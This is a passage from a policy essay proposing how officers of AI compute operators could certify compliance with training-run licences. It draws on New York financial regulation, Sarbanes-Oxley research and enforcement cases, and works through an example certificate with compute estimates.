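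The penalty also came long after the conduct, which Swedbank's chief executive, Jens Henriksson, described as "from almost a decade ago" (Swedbank, 2026).

### A second form for companies with known faults

New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, Part 500, has a better answer to the problem of known faults. It also requires a statement every April. Under amendments that DFS adopted in November 2023, a company can either certify that it "materially" complied during the previous year or file a written acknowledgment that it did not. Big I New York, an insurance agents' association, summarizes what the acknowledgment must contain:

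- every section of the rule with which the company did not materially comply
- the nature and extent of the non-compliance
- a timetable for repairs, or confirmation that the company has finished them

The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign, whichever form the company files. A certification must also be based on enough data and documents to demonstrate compliance.

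According to JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again*, a company that violated part of the rule might still be able to certify material compliance. This spares companies from reporting trivial lapses, but it also lets them treat an embarrassing lapse as trivial.

DFS penalizes poor certifications under this rule too. Healthplex, a dental-insurance administrator, agreed in 2025 to pay $2 million after a phishing attack on an employee's email account. Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways From the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* reports that, before the acknowledgment existed, the company certified compliance for several years up to 2021 despite material deficiencies.

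The amended rule is too new to judge. Companies first had to certify against all the amendments in April 2026, according to Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification* (2026). If DFS published how many companies file acknowledgments, outsiders could learn whether the acknowledgment form leads companies to disclose faults that stayed hidden under the certification form.

### Does a signature change what companies do?

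The best evidence on officer certification comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each public company to certify its financial reports, as Carlton Fields' *New York's Banking Regulator Proposes Tougher Anti-Money Laundering and Cybersecurity Enforcement Rules* explains. Another section allows up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying a false report.

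Companies' accounts became more cautious after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found that companies made smaller discretionary adjustments to their profits and recorded losses more quickly than gains. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, also found less manipulation through accounting choices, but found that companies more often improved their reported profits through real business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending. A compute operator's managers might respond similarly by moving doubtful customers to a reseller that the certificate did not cover.

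Neither study can isolate the effect of the signature, because the same act also created a body to inspect auditors and made companies assess their financial controls, and the collapse of Enron had frightened executives. In the summer of 2002, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the largest public companies to certify their recent accounts by mid-August, which allows a narrower test. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors hardly reacted, whether or not a company signed. Investors may already have guessed which companies would have trouble signing, so the result does not rule out an effect inside the companies.

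Enforcement against individuals has been difficult too. Weston Smith, a former finance chief of the hospital company HealthSouth, pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included certifying false accounts. In 2005 a jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, who said that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him. A certificate makes that defense harder only if it requires signers to state that they made inquiries.

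There is less evidence about Part 504. Standard Chartered's *New York State DFS Rule 504* (2017) describes how the bank prepared to sign the certification. The bank planned to compare its systems for five product lines with the rule, collect evidence of compliance in one place, write repair plans for any gaps and obtain assurances from senior managers across the bank. The signature prompted at least some of this useful work. But DFS had already penalized Standard Chartered twice, so the bank had more reason than most to prepare carefully.

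If the assurances become routine, each manager signs because the manager below has signed, and the form reaches the senior officer without anyone having checked the software. An operator could guard against this by asking managers for specific facts instead of assurances. A manager would find it harder to sign "The meters in hall 4 were last tested on 12 September" without checking than to sign "controls in my area are adequate".

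### Who gets the blame, and who stops looking

A certification can also put the blame on the wrong person. The 2015 proposal would have exposed chief compliance officers to criminal liability, though they often lack the power to fix what they find. Thomson Reuters quotes a specialist who warns compliance officers about an "illusion of authority", and cites Robinhood Crypto's chief compliance officer as an example of someone placed far down the organization chart. Jenner & Block notes that US banks may not buy insurance that covers their directors and officers for civil penalties imposed by federal bank regulators. A capable engineer might reasonably decline to run an operator's licence checks on these terms.

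To reduce the problem, the chief executive should sign with the head of compliance, as Part 500 requires for cybersecurity, and the head of compliance should be able to attach a statement of disagreement that the company cannot edit. If Robinhood's staff had been able to do this, the acknowledgment that Robinhood Crypto was not in compliance might have reached DFS with the certification.

The incentive not to look is harder to remove, and the research on Sarbanes-Oxley is discouraging. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) found that, among companies that corrected their accounts because of weak controls, only a minority had reported the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong.

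In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) then examined what happened to companies that had not reported their control weaknesses. They found no sign that these companies were more likely to be penalized. Lawsuits and management departures were more common at companies that had reported their weaknesses in advance, perhaps because those managers could not claim ignorance later.

A licensing body would have to reverse that incentive. It could promise not to penalize a listed gap if the operator repaired it on schedule, and impose a much larger penalty for a gap that staff knew about but the certificate omitted. It would also need to find some of the unlisted gaps through planted jobs and inspections. Otherwise, operators would still be safer leaving gaps out.

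### What a compute operator's officers could truthfully sign

A certificate for compute operators could combine New York's demand for active checking with the list of faults from Part 500. The chief executive and head of compliance would certify that:

1. Schedule A lists every site where the operator or its subsidiaries ran AI chips during the year, and every reseller that rented them.
2. The controls in Schedule B operated at those sites all year, except on the dates listed in Schedule C. Schedule B includes each change to an alert threshold and the reason for it.
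3. Independent testers carried out the tests in Schedule D, which gives all the results, including failures.
4. Schedule C lists every material gap that the signers know of, or that staff, auditors or testers reported to the compliance unit, with the date of repair.
5. For every licensed run, the metered operations, dates and sites stayed within the licence, except in the cases listed in Schedule E.
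6. The signers questioned the heads of engineering, sales and each site, and hold their signed answers.

Suppose the Norwegian operator that hosted Tallberg AI fills this in. In Schedule D, it reports that testers placed 12 orders with forged or expired licences and it refused them all. Testers also ran 60 undeclared training jobs, and the software caught 57. In Schedule C, it reports that a new hall of 2,000 H100s went unmetered for three weeks in October. Even at peak speed, those chips could have performed only about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of a 10^26 run. In Schedule E, it reports that a run on 25,000 chips continued for two days after its licence expired, performing about 2.2 × 10^24 operations in that time.

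This operator could not sign New York's form, although its program is fairly good. Its certificate is much more useful to the licensing body than an unqualified yes, because an inspector could repeat some of the tests, compare Schedule E with the registry and ask for the repair records from October.

The word "material" needs a definition, or operators will interpret it to suit themselves. The licensing body could define a material gap as, for example, any that might have let 10^25 operations go uncounted. Disclosing the unmetered hall would then be optional, but disclosing three unmetered weeks on the 25,000-chip cluster would not, since even at normal speed the cluster would have performed about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in that time.

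The certification should not include a seventh statement that no unlicensed training run took place, because no officer could know that. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some customer trained a model without a licence during the year, and that the software would detect such a run 95 percent of the time. If the software raises no alert, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent. But if the customer disguised the training and the software detects only half of disguised runs, the chance is still about 5 percent. A run split among several operators might raise no alert.

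Adding "to the best of my knowledge" would make the seventh statement truthful but nearly worthless, because officers could sign it more easily the less they had checked. It might also do harm, since a politician could cite the certificates as proof that nobody was training in secret.

| Statement | What the officers rely on | How a regulator could disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The software caught 57 of 60 planted jobs | The testers' report | Ask the testers, or repeat the tests |
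| The list of known gaps is complete | Reports to the compliance unit | Find an email about a gap that is missing |
| Metered use stayed within the licences | Meter readings and registry records | Compare the registry's totals, or test the meters |
| No unlicensed run took place | The absence of alerts | Find an unlicensed run, perhaps years later |

Personal criminal penalties should apply only to statements that the signer knew were false. The 2015 proposal's standard, which covered "incorrect" certifications, would be especially unfair here, since a 1% counting error on a large run amounts to 10^24 operations. Civil penalties for the company could cover carelessness.

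The list of gaps would help anyone planning to evade the checks, so it should go only to the licensing body, which would then need very good security. Under New York's Part 504, by contrast, the bank keeps the list until an examiner asks for it.

A yearly certificate would also arrive too late to stop a violation. Tallberg's run ended on 6 July, so a certificate due the following April would reach the licensing body nine months later. Day-to-day checks would have to rely on automatic meter reports. For licensed runs, the head of compliance could also sign a one-page version of the fifth statement within 30 days of the end of training. There are perhaps a few hundred such runs a year worldwide, so this would be a small burden.

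### Signatories in another country

A false certification matters only if somebody can act on it, which depends on where the signatory and the company are. New York's definition of a senior officer already includes people responsible for the New York branch of a foreign bank, and Kleiner and Gonzalez's *NY DFS Consent Order Offers Lessons on Transparency in Government Investigations* describes DFS as taking a global view of its authority to gather information. DFS has leverage because foreign banks want to keep their New York branches. A licensing body could have similar leverage if operators needed its authorization to host large training runs.

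Swedbank shows the weakness of relying on a local officer, because its New York branch answered for a group whose important facts were in Stockholm and the Baltic states. At a data center, the local officer could have the facts but lack the authority to act on them. If an American company owned a site in Norway, for example, the site manager would know whether the meters work but could not overrule the head of sales in the United States, and the chief executive, who could, would never have seen the meters. Both should sign, the manager for the site's records and tests and the chief executive for the whole company.

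If local law prevents the operator from sending some customer records abroad, Schedule A should name the records and the law so that the licensing body can ask the local regulator to inspect the records. Swedbank left out its subsidiaries without saying so, which made the omission far worse.

Prosecuting an individual across borders is slow and can cause a diplomatic dispute. In December 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. China detained two Canadians days later. In September 2021, Meng reached an agreement with US prosecutors and returned home, and China released the two men. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens.

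Each country in a licensing regime would therefore need to make it a crime under its own law to knowingly sign a false certificate, and prosecute its own residents who do so. If a government declined to prosecute in order to protect its national cloud company, the licensing body could still withdraw the site's authorization without an arrest.

If a government is behind a hidden training run, an officer's signature provides as little assurance as a local audit, because the officer might face prison for refusing to sign. A certificate from such a country should not reduce the number of inspections, and the licensing body should avoid punishing an officer who signed under such pressure and later told the truth.
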